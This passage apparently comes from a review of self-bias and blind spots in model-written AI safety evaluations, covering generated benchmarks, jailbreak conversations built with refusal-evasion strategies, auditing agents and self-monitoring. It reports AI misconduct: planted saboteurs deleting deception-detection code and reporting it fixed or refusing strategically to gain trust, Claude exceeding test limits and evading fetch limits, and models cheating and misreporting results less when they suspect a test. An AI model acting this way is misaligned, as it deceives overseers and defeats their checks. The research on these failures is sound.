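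In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had the generator write questions from documents. Software split each document into sections, and the generator listed the topics in each section and wrote one question and answer per topic. The researchers compared these questions with human-written ones about the same passages, taken from 12 existing data sets. When five generators contributed questions to a multiple-choice test, the test's ranking of 13 models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the human-written questions.

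The choice of generator mattered a lot. For multiple-choice questions, the correlation was 0.92 with Llama-4-Maverick as the only generator and 0.25 with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such detailed questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. For open-ended questions, which are closer to safety tests, the correlation was only 0.61 when the mixed set of generators wrote the questions.

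Majurski and Matuszek also rebuilt part of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks and got a rank correlation of 0.83. They checked 120 of these questions by hand and found 111 completely accurate, an error rate of 7.5%.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used 25 models to write almost 63,000 documents for a test of library cataloguing. Each document had an assigned subject, which served as the label. Four language models then classified the documents by subject. One scored about five percentage points lower on documents written by models from its own family, and the other three scored 0.1 to 2.7 points higher. Bommarito found no consistent family advantage.

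The subject test also ranked 24 text-analysis models in much the same order as two human-made collections did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.77. But the scores were higher on the generated documents, where a group of 21 models averaged about 0.80, compared with 0.43 on passages from old books and 0.52 on library records. One reason is that 19.1% of the generated documents named their own subject in the first 200 words, compared with 6.1% of the book passages.

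### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the generator's own rank is considered separately from the other models' ranks. A high rank correlation is compatible with strong self-bias. The usual formula for n models is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in each model's rank. Suppose one of 13 models wrongly rises five places on its own test, pushing five others down by one, while the other seven keep their ranks. Then Σd² is 25 + 5 = 30 and the correlation is still 0.92, slightly higher than Majurski and Matuszek's 0.91. Their result is good evidence that a generated test can rank other developers' models, but it doesn't rule out that each generator favoured itself.

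The source of the correct answers explains more of the difference. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the generator wrote the labels, and the labels were the main source of self-bias. Gill and colleagues took the answers from people, and Bommarito fixed them in advance. Neither study found a consistent advantage for the generator or its family. *RankJudge* doesn't fit this pattern, probably because the generator still decided what each flaw looked like.

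Source documents reduce the problem in another way, because the generator doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. A model that never learned what a cold remedy contains can read the ingredients on the package leaflet, write a question about them and label the answer correctly. The target model then has to answer without the leaflet. This works only if somebody includes the leaflet among the source documents. The generator still chooses the topics within each section, and Majurski and Matuszek found that some generators added material from memory.

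Self-bias also matters less when the models differ widely in performance. Xu and colleagues had their three leading models test three weaker ones, Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large and Qwen3-32B, on texts in Bemba. All three tests ranked the weaker models in the same order, with clear gaps between them. The leading models disagreed only when they ranked each other. Developers who compare a new model with its closest competitors or its previous version are usually looking for small differences, like those among the leading models, and a modest self-bias could reverse them.

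## Checks for self-bias in published safety benchmarks

The experiments with translation, mathematics and reading suggest that a model can gain from helping to write its own test. Safety benchmarks built with language models could have the same problem, but few of their makers have published a check for it. Statistical checks of any kind are uncommon in the field. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

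### A benchmark built from refusals

The most detailed check concerns a Japanese test of medical ethics. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, wanted to know whether a persistent user could talk a model into giving unethical medical advice. They started from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, and models did most of the remaining work:

1. Five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, wrote ten harmful questions per guideline, or 3,350 in all.
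2. Five other models from the same families answered the questions. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of the five refused it, which software detected from phrases such as "I cannot answer". This left 1,935 questions.
3. DeepSeek-R1 developed seven strategies for getting past a refusal.
4. Four models, from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, used these strategies to turn the questions into about 50,000 conversations.
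5. The researchers drew a sample of 2,345 conversations with three user messages each, and medical professionals reviewed it.
6. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores.

One conversation is based on a request for ways to make uninsured foreign patients pay before treatment. The user first claims to be a graduate student studying hospital history, then a screenwriter working on a drama, and finally asks for an "operations manual" for one of its characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku's three replies scored 10, 6 and 1.

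Keeping only the prompts that a model refused makes that model look safer. The rule here is milder, because a question could stay in the test even if only two of the five models refused it. But the researchers dropped 1,415 questions, 42% of the total, because at most one model refused them. Some were probably harmless, but others may have been harmful questions that four or all five models were willing to answer, which are the ones a safety test needs most. Refusal counts can't be used to separate the two kinds, though a doctor could do so by reading the dropped questions. The software also counted a reply as an answer if the model declined in words that were not on the software's list.

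### Fifteen related models and three outsiders

Liu and colleagues ran several analyses to check whether the filter favoured the model families that took part in it. One compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three models from other families: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

| Family | Number of models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
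| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outsiders | 3 | 6.17 |

The 15 related models averaged about 1.1 points more than the unrelated models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues argue that a biased filter should have raised all five families above the unrelated models. Only Claude and GPT scored much higher, which they attribute to strong safety training.

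Three outsiders are too few to support this conclusion. The significance test compares each related model with each outsider, 45 pairings in all, and counts how often the related model scores higher. In the exact form of the test, a p-value of 0.30 means the related models scored higher in 32 pairings, but they needed 40 for a significant result. If two outsiders had lost to all 15 related models and the third had beaten six of them, the result would still not have been significant.

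The researchers also estimated the size of the difference by repeatedly resampling the models. The 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points. It just excludes zero, which, taken at face value, suggests that the related models score higher. But intervals based on three models tend to be too narrow, so a difference of zero remains plausible. Treating each of the 2,345 conversations as a separate observation gave a significant difference (p < 0.001), but that shows only that these 15 models did better than these three, not why they did.

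A deeper problem with the argument about the five families is that each family's score combines how safe its models are with any help they got from the filter. Gemini's 5.66 might have been 5.0 on an independent test, in which case the filter helped it even though it still finished below the outsiders. The filter would also have helped some families more than others. If Claude and GPT models supplied most of the refusals, it favoured the two families that scored highest. Measuring self-bias would have required a second set of questions that none of the five families had filtered.

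DeepSeek-R1's many roles make DeepSeek's low score look like better evidence against self-bias, but the attack strategies may have lowered that score by suiting the model's particular weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions, developed the strategies, wrote conversations and judged the replies. It also took the test for this analysis, although the main results leave it out because it was a judge. The search for strategies compared more and less successful attacks on a target, which also seems to have been DeepSeek-R1, so it may have been an adversary model as well. Its family's part in the filtering, by contrast, would have raised its score.

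Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model in the main results that had also filtered the questions. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that filtering gave it no advantage. But Opus 4.1 is the stronger model and might be expected to score higher anyway. Sonnet 4 also outscored the third Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, which had not filtered the questions and whose score must be about 8.0 given the family's average of 8.81. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the filter's effect, because the three models differ in quality as well as in exposure to the questions.

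### How families handle their own attacks

A better-designed analysis compared each model family's scores on conversations written by its own models with its scores on conversations written by other families. For Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the researchers sampled 300 conversations of each kind. They adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average across all conversations and the conversation's average across all models. The remainder measured how much better or worse the model did than its general strength and the conversation's difficulty would predict.

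| Family | Own conversations minus others' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.11 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | −0.09 | 0.20 |

No family did better on its own conversations. For Gemini and Qwen, the published test statistics imply margins of error of about 0.2 points or less, so a large advantage is unlikely. This is good evidence about the effect of writing the conversations, but not about the effect of the filter. Every conversation in the comparison grew out of a question that had passed the same filter, so the comparison cannot detect any help the filter gave.

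Claude's result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's high ranking is, if anything, an underestimate, but the strongest Claude models already averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left them little room to score higher on easy conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all models average 8.0 on the conversations Claude wrote and 6.0 on the others, while Claude models average 9.3 and 8.4. Claude models score higher on the conversations Claude wrote, but their lead over the average shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.3, so the adjusted difference would be −1.1. A negative difference could therefore mean only that Claude writes mild attacks. The raw averages for each writer would settle the question, but the researchers give only the adjusted differences.

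Claude models may also actually be worse at resisting attacks by other Claude models. A model that disguises a harmful request has to decide what an innocent request looks like. If a related model relies on the same idea when it answers, the disguise is likely to work. In most of the translation and mathematics experiments, similarities between the writer and the test-taker raised the score, because the test-taker only had to give the expected answer. In an attack, they could lower the score, because the writer is trying to get past the test-taker's judgement.

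The researchers dropped any conversation the generator refused to write, which might add to the effect. If Claude refused to write requests it recognised as harmful, more of the requests it did write would be harmful ones it had failed to recognise, and a related model might miss those too. This probably explains little of the difference, because refusals and network errors together removed only a small share of the conversations.

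Liu and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limitations. They accept that some filtering effect may remain, because the filtering and tested models share training ancestry even where the versions differ. They recommend that people or fully independent models validate the questions in future.

### Building the same test with two generators

Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) built their test, *ROLECONFLICTBENCH*, twice to check for self-bias. The test concerns social judgement more than harm. GPT-4.1 wrote 13,914 short stories in which the narrator has two roles that make conflicting demands. In one, a judge is sitting down to read the file for a routine hearing two weeks away when he learns that his son has been caught shoplifting. The target model has to advise which role to put first.

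Every situation has an urgency level from 1 to 3. A model that always put the more urgent role first, and chose at random when two were equally urgent, would score 0. A model that always chose at random would score 50. Lower scores are better. Three people checked a sample of 300 urgency labels, and the majority agreed with 98% of them. All ten models in the main results did worse than random choice, mostly because they favoured certain roles, such as air traffic controller, however urgent the other demand was.

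To test whether GPT-4.1 had an advantage, the researchers built a second version with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the generator and ran four of the models on it.

| Target model | Score on GPT-4.1's version | Change on Gemini 2.5 Flash's version | Score on Gemini 2.5 Flash's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | −5.81 | 66.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | +0.23 | 73.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | −1.04 | 75.49 |
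| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.41 | −1.10 | 79.31 |

Shin and colleagues see "a clear absence of self-preference advantage", because Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both versions of the test and the ranking of the four models stayed the same. That does show that GPT-4.1 didn't come first by writing the test. But the scores changed as they would under self-bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.8 points higher on the version it wrote, while no other model's score moved by more than 1.1. Its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 points to 7.2.

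The researchers built each version only once and give no margins of error for these scores, so the change might have another cause. If Gemini had written clearer stories, though, the other three models should have improved by more than they did. The generator's way of describing urgent situations is a more likely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash may respond more readily to its own ways of signalling urgency, much as the generators in *RankJudge* seemed to detect the kinds of flaw they had planted. A third version written by an unrelated model would help show whether the first two favoured their generators.

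### One model in every role

Bloom, the tool by Gupta and colleagues, writes a new test each time from a description of the behaviour that a researcher wants to measure. It works in four stages:

- **Understanding:** a model reads the description, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
- **Ideation:** a model invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour. It specifies the situation, the user and the instructions to the target model.
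- **Rollout:** a model acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and simulating the output of any software the target tries to use.
- **Judgment:** a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour, and another summarises the whole set.

Researchers can choose a different model for each stage, but in the published comparison Claude Opus 4.1 handled every stage. The comparison tested 16 models, including other Claude models and their rivals, for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when supposed to judge neutrally. Each model went through three suites of 100 conversations per behaviour. The rate was the share of conversations that scored 7 or more.

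The same Claude model, Opus 4.1, devised, conducted and scored all 19,200 conversations. In the tests for self-favouring, it also had the identity of the model being tested, which it needed to detect when a model chose its own work. A Claude model was therefore assessing whether other Claude models and their competitors judged fairly.

In one of their validation tests of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. They then checked whether Bloom could distinguish these models from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This shows that Bloom can detect a marked tendency that somebody has already described. It doesn't test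 whether Opus 4.1 would think of the situations in which a Claude model without hidden instructions fails. Every target was a Claude model, so the test also can't show whether Bloom treats rival models equally.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of any judge they tried, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers note that these two models may have done best partly because the judge's instructions were refined by studying their mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, about three each, which is too few to show whether Opus 4.1 is more lenient towards Claude than towards other models. All 40 also came from scenarios that a model had already generated.

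Changing the model at one stage can change the results considerably. When the researchers asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. They also had four models act out the same scenarios with three of the odd Claude models. Opus 4.1 was best at bringing out the odd behaviour. GPT-5 hardly brought out the growing enthusiasm. The gap between the odd and ordinary models was one point with GPT-5, compared with about six points with the other three.

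Opus 4.1 may be a better tester, or a Claude model may be particularly good at provoking other Claude models, which would make them look worse than their rivals in the published comparison. If a Claude judge is lenient toward other Claude models, that would make them look better. The researchers could find out which effect is stronger by repeating the 16-model comparison with a rival such as GPT-5 in every role and checking whether the Claude models do better or worse relative to the others.

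A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. Only four of the 16 models regularly remarked that they seemed to be in a test or that the situation was not what it appeared: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. Three of the four are Claude models, like the model that wrote the scenarios, which may make its scenarios easier for them to recognise. They may also just be newer, or more inclined to mention their suspicions. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing conversations that scored high for test recognition, lack of realism or invalidity slightly raised the measured rate of self-favouring.

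### What a check of each question leaves out

Most makers of model-written tests check whether the questions are good, which is simpler than checking for self-bias. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2023), first released in 2022 by a team mostly at Anthropic, is the best-known early example. The team used language models to write tests of 154 behaviours, from agreeableness to a stated desire for power. Crowdworkers then checked a sample from each test. Across 133 of the tests, they judged 95.7% of the labels correct and rated the questions' relevance 4.4 out of 5 on average.

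Those are good results, but they describe only the questions in the test. Suppose pharmacists check 100 questions from the medication test and approve 96. They could get the same result whether questions about hidden ingredients make up 5% of the test or none of it. Checking all 1,000 questions wouldn't help either, because the approval rate would still cover only questions that were written.

Perez and colleagues describe how their method could lose questions. For most of the tests, the generator wrote 5,000 statements for each label, and a second model kept at most the 500 whose labels it was most confident about. The second model had also scored the generator's replies during the generator's training, and the models being tested had been trained in the same way. The researchers noticed that the filter sometimes favoured typical examples, and crowdworkers found that most questions tested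 strong versions of a behaviour. Borderline cases, where a model's behaviour might be least predictable, were therefore probably the most likely to be lost.

A set of questions can have correct labels and still fail to test what it was meant to test. When Perez and colleagues asked for statements that would distinguish someone who shared the views of the philosopher Derek Parfit, the generator often wrote statements that almost anyone would reject, such as "I support slavery". The label was right, since Parfit would have disagreed, but disagreeing would not distinguish someone who shared his views from most other people. The generator also struggled with subjects it understood poorly, including cryptography and steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary text. The researchers expected this to improve with better models.

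Humans wrote roughly a third of the questions in the tests about risks from advanced AI, and models wrote the rest. Researchers later re-examined these tests by running two models on both kinds of question. GPT-3.5's answers differed by an average of 14 percentage points between the human-written and model-written versions of the same test, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23 points. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The researchers also found that the answer key was reversed for some of the power-seeking questions, which may explain part of that gap.

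A model judge gave the model-written questions an average quality score of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones, but the two sets were not interchangeable as tests. With a newer generator, the researchers reduced the differences to 2 or 3 points, but only after they extracted the topics of the human-written questions and told the generator to cover them. This shows that the choice of topics can change the result, which no quality score for single questions would reveal. It doesn't prove that the human-written questions were the better test, because people have blind spots too.

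Shin and colleagues at first gave GPT-4.1 only the names of two roles, and it wrote stories on a narrow range of topics. Doctors almost always appeared in life-threatening emergencies, judges in courtrooms and telemarketers on sales calls. Each story could have passed a check for realism, but together they left out most of what doctors and judges do. To correct this, the researchers had the model first list ordinary expectations for each role, such as keeping up with new laws, and they checked by hand that the lists covered more than one stereotype.

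### Attacks that resemble one another

Model-written attacks have the same problem. Developers increasingly use models for *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) argues that attacking models tend to write similar prompts, so they find the same failures repeatedly and miss others. Its search method instead keeps an archive of different kinds of attacks. The search found very different weak points in four target models, which suggests that a narrow set of attacks could make one model look much safer than another by chance.

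Training an attacker can make its prompts even more alike. A common method rewards the attacker for each prompt according to how harmful the target's response is. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) points out that an attacker trained only to maximise this reward ends up repeating a single successful prompt. If one attack earns a reward of 0.9 and another 0.8, an attacker that fully maximised the reward would never write the second, although it works nearly as well. The paper proposes training the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. With only these two attacks, it would write the first 53% of the time and the second 47%.

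Checks on single outputs don't detect this loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about training, where a model can settle into a small range of outputs that all do well on the chosen measure. The problem appears only when someone examines the variety of the outputs as a set. A model judge can catch some of it, but only if it is told to assess variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) likewise recommends tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

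In Bloom, the model that summarises a set of tests also rates how varied they are. In one experiment, its ratings closely followed the variety that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. At the lowest setting they describe, the 50 tests were ten scenarios plus four variations on each. But the rating only compares the scenarios with one another, so 50 very different scenarios could be rated highly even if they all avoided the same weak point.

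The Japanese medical test contains roughly 50,000 conversations but covers a narrow range of attacks. Each conversation uses one of DeepSeek-R1's seven strategies, all of which present the request as scholarship, history or fiction. None covers a hospital administrator who bluntly demands a way round the consent rules, or a frightened relative who begs for a drug. Liu and colleagues found that models scored about equally well against all seven strategies, and concluded that current models lack strong defences against a diverse range of attacks. The scores may also be similar because the strategies resemble one another.

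### How many benchmarks state what they omit

Makers of safety benchmarks seldom examine coverage directly. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, including many written by people. They found that 81% test only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance, and 68% use single exchanges instead of conversations. Only 34% specify which risks they cover or leave out. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as approximate.

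They recommend that every benchmark list its known blind spots. Its makers can list the ones they are aware of, such as the exclusion of long conversations. A blind spot shared by the generator, the filter and the researchers is harder to list because the researchers would not know about it.

Yu and colleagues found that only two of the 210 benchmarks used a method that uncovered entirely unforeseen risks, and one was the model-written collection by Perez and colleagues. Its questions showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models' answers matched the user's stated view more than 90% of the time. The tests also showed that more training on human feedback made models more likely to say that they didn't want to be shut down. A model can therefore help to write tests that reveal serious faults in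 models of its own family. However, the researchers had chosen which behaviours to test, so the generator had to write questions about topics that it might not have raised on its own.

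## Comparing test results with audits and deployed behaviour

Finding what a test leaves out requires a source other than the test's own questions, such as a person who reads the transcripts, an outside tester, a user complaint or a record of real use.

A developer may never learn of a failure, even if a test provokes it and a judge recognises it. In the best-documented case, the evidence was lost in the final summary.

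### Three saboteurs in a blind audit

Before Anthropic releases a model, an automated agent tests it in many staged situations and reports how it behaved. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether this audit would catch a model that sabotages the company.

The researchers used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two harmless and three saboteurs. To make a saboteur, they gave a model hidden instructions to damage Anthropic's work and recorded its replies. They then removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning from the records and trained a copy of the model on what was left. Two saboteurs were trained on replies from a model told to be subtle, and the third on replies from a model told to do as much damage as possible. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models, one saboteur deleted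 the patterns the program used to detect deception and reported that the program was fixed.

The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. On its own, it exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

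The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage by the two subtle saboteurs in its scores and summaries for single transcripts, but the overall report left it out and the average scores barely moved. In an invented example, 2,100 transcripts average 2 on a ten-point scale of bad behaviour. If ten of them scored 9 instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.03. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

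The averages were especially unhelpful because even the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5. They also warn that the absolute scores mean little, because the scores depend on an arbitrary mix of prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

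The exercise is good evidence that somebody should read the worst transcripts. It is much weaker evidence about blind spots, because the researchers had planted the fault in the target models and the auditing agent didn't share it. Bowman also knew he was looking for sabotage, and he worked from transcripts the agent had produced, so he too would have missed any failure that the agent's scenarios never provoked.

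The same limit applies to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which an agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

### Incidents that turned up elsewhere

A model can also miss a failure because nobody gives it the right transcript. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

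The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Among them was a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about the scope of the search, but because Claude made the final judgements, the 9.2 million could still include an intrusion that Claude didn't recognise.

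The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another serious failure in a test where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the 21% does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

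Logs of everyday work can reveal less dramatic failures that a test writer, human or model, might not think of, because someone reading them doesn't need to have anticipated a failure to notice it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

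### Cases that users flag

Users can report failures that no test includes. OpenAI's October 2026 system card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has one section on cases flagged by users and another on challenging prompts. Both kinds of case help find faults, but neither shows how often the models fail in ordinary use, because users flag conversations that went wrong and developers pick challenging prompts for their difficulty.

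According to an earlier OpenAI card, for GPT-5.6, the company introduced its set of challenging prompts because models were doing too well on its older tests. The prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI says the tests were "deliberately created to be difficult" and that the scores reflect this.

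OpenAI's existing models thus served as the adversary model, even though the conversations came from real users. A new model's gains on the set may therefore overstate its progress, as happened with BERT. The GPT-5.6 card also has a section on forecasting changes in disallowed content by simulating deployment, which comes closer to estimating what will happen after release.

Complaints also miss some errors, because users can report only the ones they notice. With the failure rates given earlier for the medication example, hidden ingredients account for about 76% of the target model's failures in real use. Suppose users report only one in a hundred hidden-ingredient failures, because someone who is told that two medicines are safe together has no reason to complain, but report one in five of the other failures. Hidden ingredients would then make up only about 14% of the reports, and a test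 built from those reports would include the problem but underrepresent it.

### Letting a tool choose what to test

Records of real use can lose much of their value when a developer lets a model decide what to look for in them. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Hamel Husain (2026), who teaches a course on evaluating AI products, describes testing an Anthropic plugin that helps developers build tests for their own applications. He and a colleague tried it on recorded conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

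Claude first suggested several possible failures, asked them to pick one to test, and recommended the rules for transferring calls. Neither of them had read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether the problem was real or important. They accepted the recommendation anyway because they thought a typical user would.

Claude later showed them how many cases had each label and asked whether they would have scored any differently, which they couldn't answer without seeing the cases. It also combined four checks into a single pass or fail. These included whether the assistant had asked for confirmation more than once and whether it had talked during the transfer.

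Husain was nevertheless impressed by the problems the plugin found, including some with formatting and with handing callers over to staff. Other automatic tools he had tried had missed them. He objected to the order of the work, since he would want to explore the data before settling on a test. The plugin's developer told Husain he would update it in response.

This trial shows how a person can approve each step without adding any independent knowledge. A pharmacist who has to choose between overdoses, children's doses and pregnancy may well pick a sensible topic and never think of cold remedies. Because this was only one trial of a commercial application, it doesn't show that Claude overlooks dangerous failures.

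### When Claude reviews its own conversations

The best evidence for self-review comes from live use. In the monitoring method Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 assessed its own conversations and caught 78% of those another classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Each assessment also records the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused.

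The meaning of the 78% depends on the other classifier. Zhang and colleagues call it "a stronger prompted classifier", which means a more capable model with written instructions to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's detection classifiers as Claude models with special instructions or extra training, so this classifier is very probably a Claude model too.

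Training also pushed other Claude models to agree with Claude Mythos Preview. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Mythos Preview wrote the example assessments from which these models learned. A second stage of training rewarded them partly for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. The article notes that a model trained this way will miss whatever its teacher misses.

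Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the classifier and the self-assessment both miss the same 200. If the classifier catches the other 800 and the self-assessment catches 624 of those, the self-assessment's detection rate measured against the classifier is 78%, but its true rate is 62.4%. The measured rate could also be 78% if the two had no shared blind spot, so no level of agreement between them can show whether they share one.

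Some of the other results are harder to explain as imitation. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the models caught these kinds of misuse almost as often as before, including at least 80% of the fraud. 凤凰网 also reports that, across four model sizes, detection rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The larger models probably understand misuse better, though part of the increase could come from closer agreement with the classifier, including on its mistakes.

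The misuse the method has uncovered is more persuasive than any of these rates. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September the method exposed a group using Claude to write online scam scripts. It has also found cases where Claude itself took actions the user hadn't authorised.

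A model can therefore recognise misuse in its own conversations that separate monitoring tools miss. If self-assessment flags real misuse that the other classifier misses, the published comparison records a false positive for self-assessment.

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 999 false ones. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. It doesn't use the flags to block requests as they arrive, because attackers could see which requests failed and rephrase them. In a test, live blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%.

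Grouping also makes up for random misses. If Claude caught only one in ten harmful conversations, but its misses were independent, a customer with 50 harmful conversations would still have a 99.5% chance of being flagged at least once. In a blind spot the misses aren't independent, and the customer might never be flagged. A model that deceives users on purpose is a further problem, since it could also lie in its assessment.

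### Scenarios that look like tests

One of the saboteurs in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues refused an order to release another model without permission. In its private reasoning, it considered whether the order was a trap and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do real damage later. A judge who saw only the refusal would have marked it as safe.

A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is, even if the test has the right mix of cases. The earlier algebra depends on the model failing on a given input as often in a test as in real use. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the measured failure rate is too low, and reweighting the cases will not correct it.

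Scenarios written by a model may be easier to recognise as tests, for instance because they are too tidy. Bloom's results left open whether models related to the writer are better at noticing this. Models also recognise tests other than staged safety scenarios. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a known test of web research and then decrypted the answers.

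Anthropic tries to measure recognition in its audits by scoring transcripts out of 10. A score of 6 or more means the recognition was linked to a particular choice or action. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card barely estimates the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour.

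The omission matters because the 43% is compatible with different conclusions. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds 20 failures. If all 20 come from the 570 transcripts in which recognition played no such part, the failure rate there is 3.5%, and the model may be less safe than the overall rate of 2% suggests. If all 20 come from the other 430, the model may have misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real.

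A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In a test reported on the forum LessWrong in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so the result probably also applies to Mythos 5.2, the model with the 43% figure.

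The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model about a test also differs from letting it notice on its own. The model may have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests, in which case even 34% is too low.

Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on recognisable traps. If that is right, the trap results overstate the difference in honesty between the two models.

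The automated judge marked several of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. The human reviewer, peralice, skimmed them and thought the judge was wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

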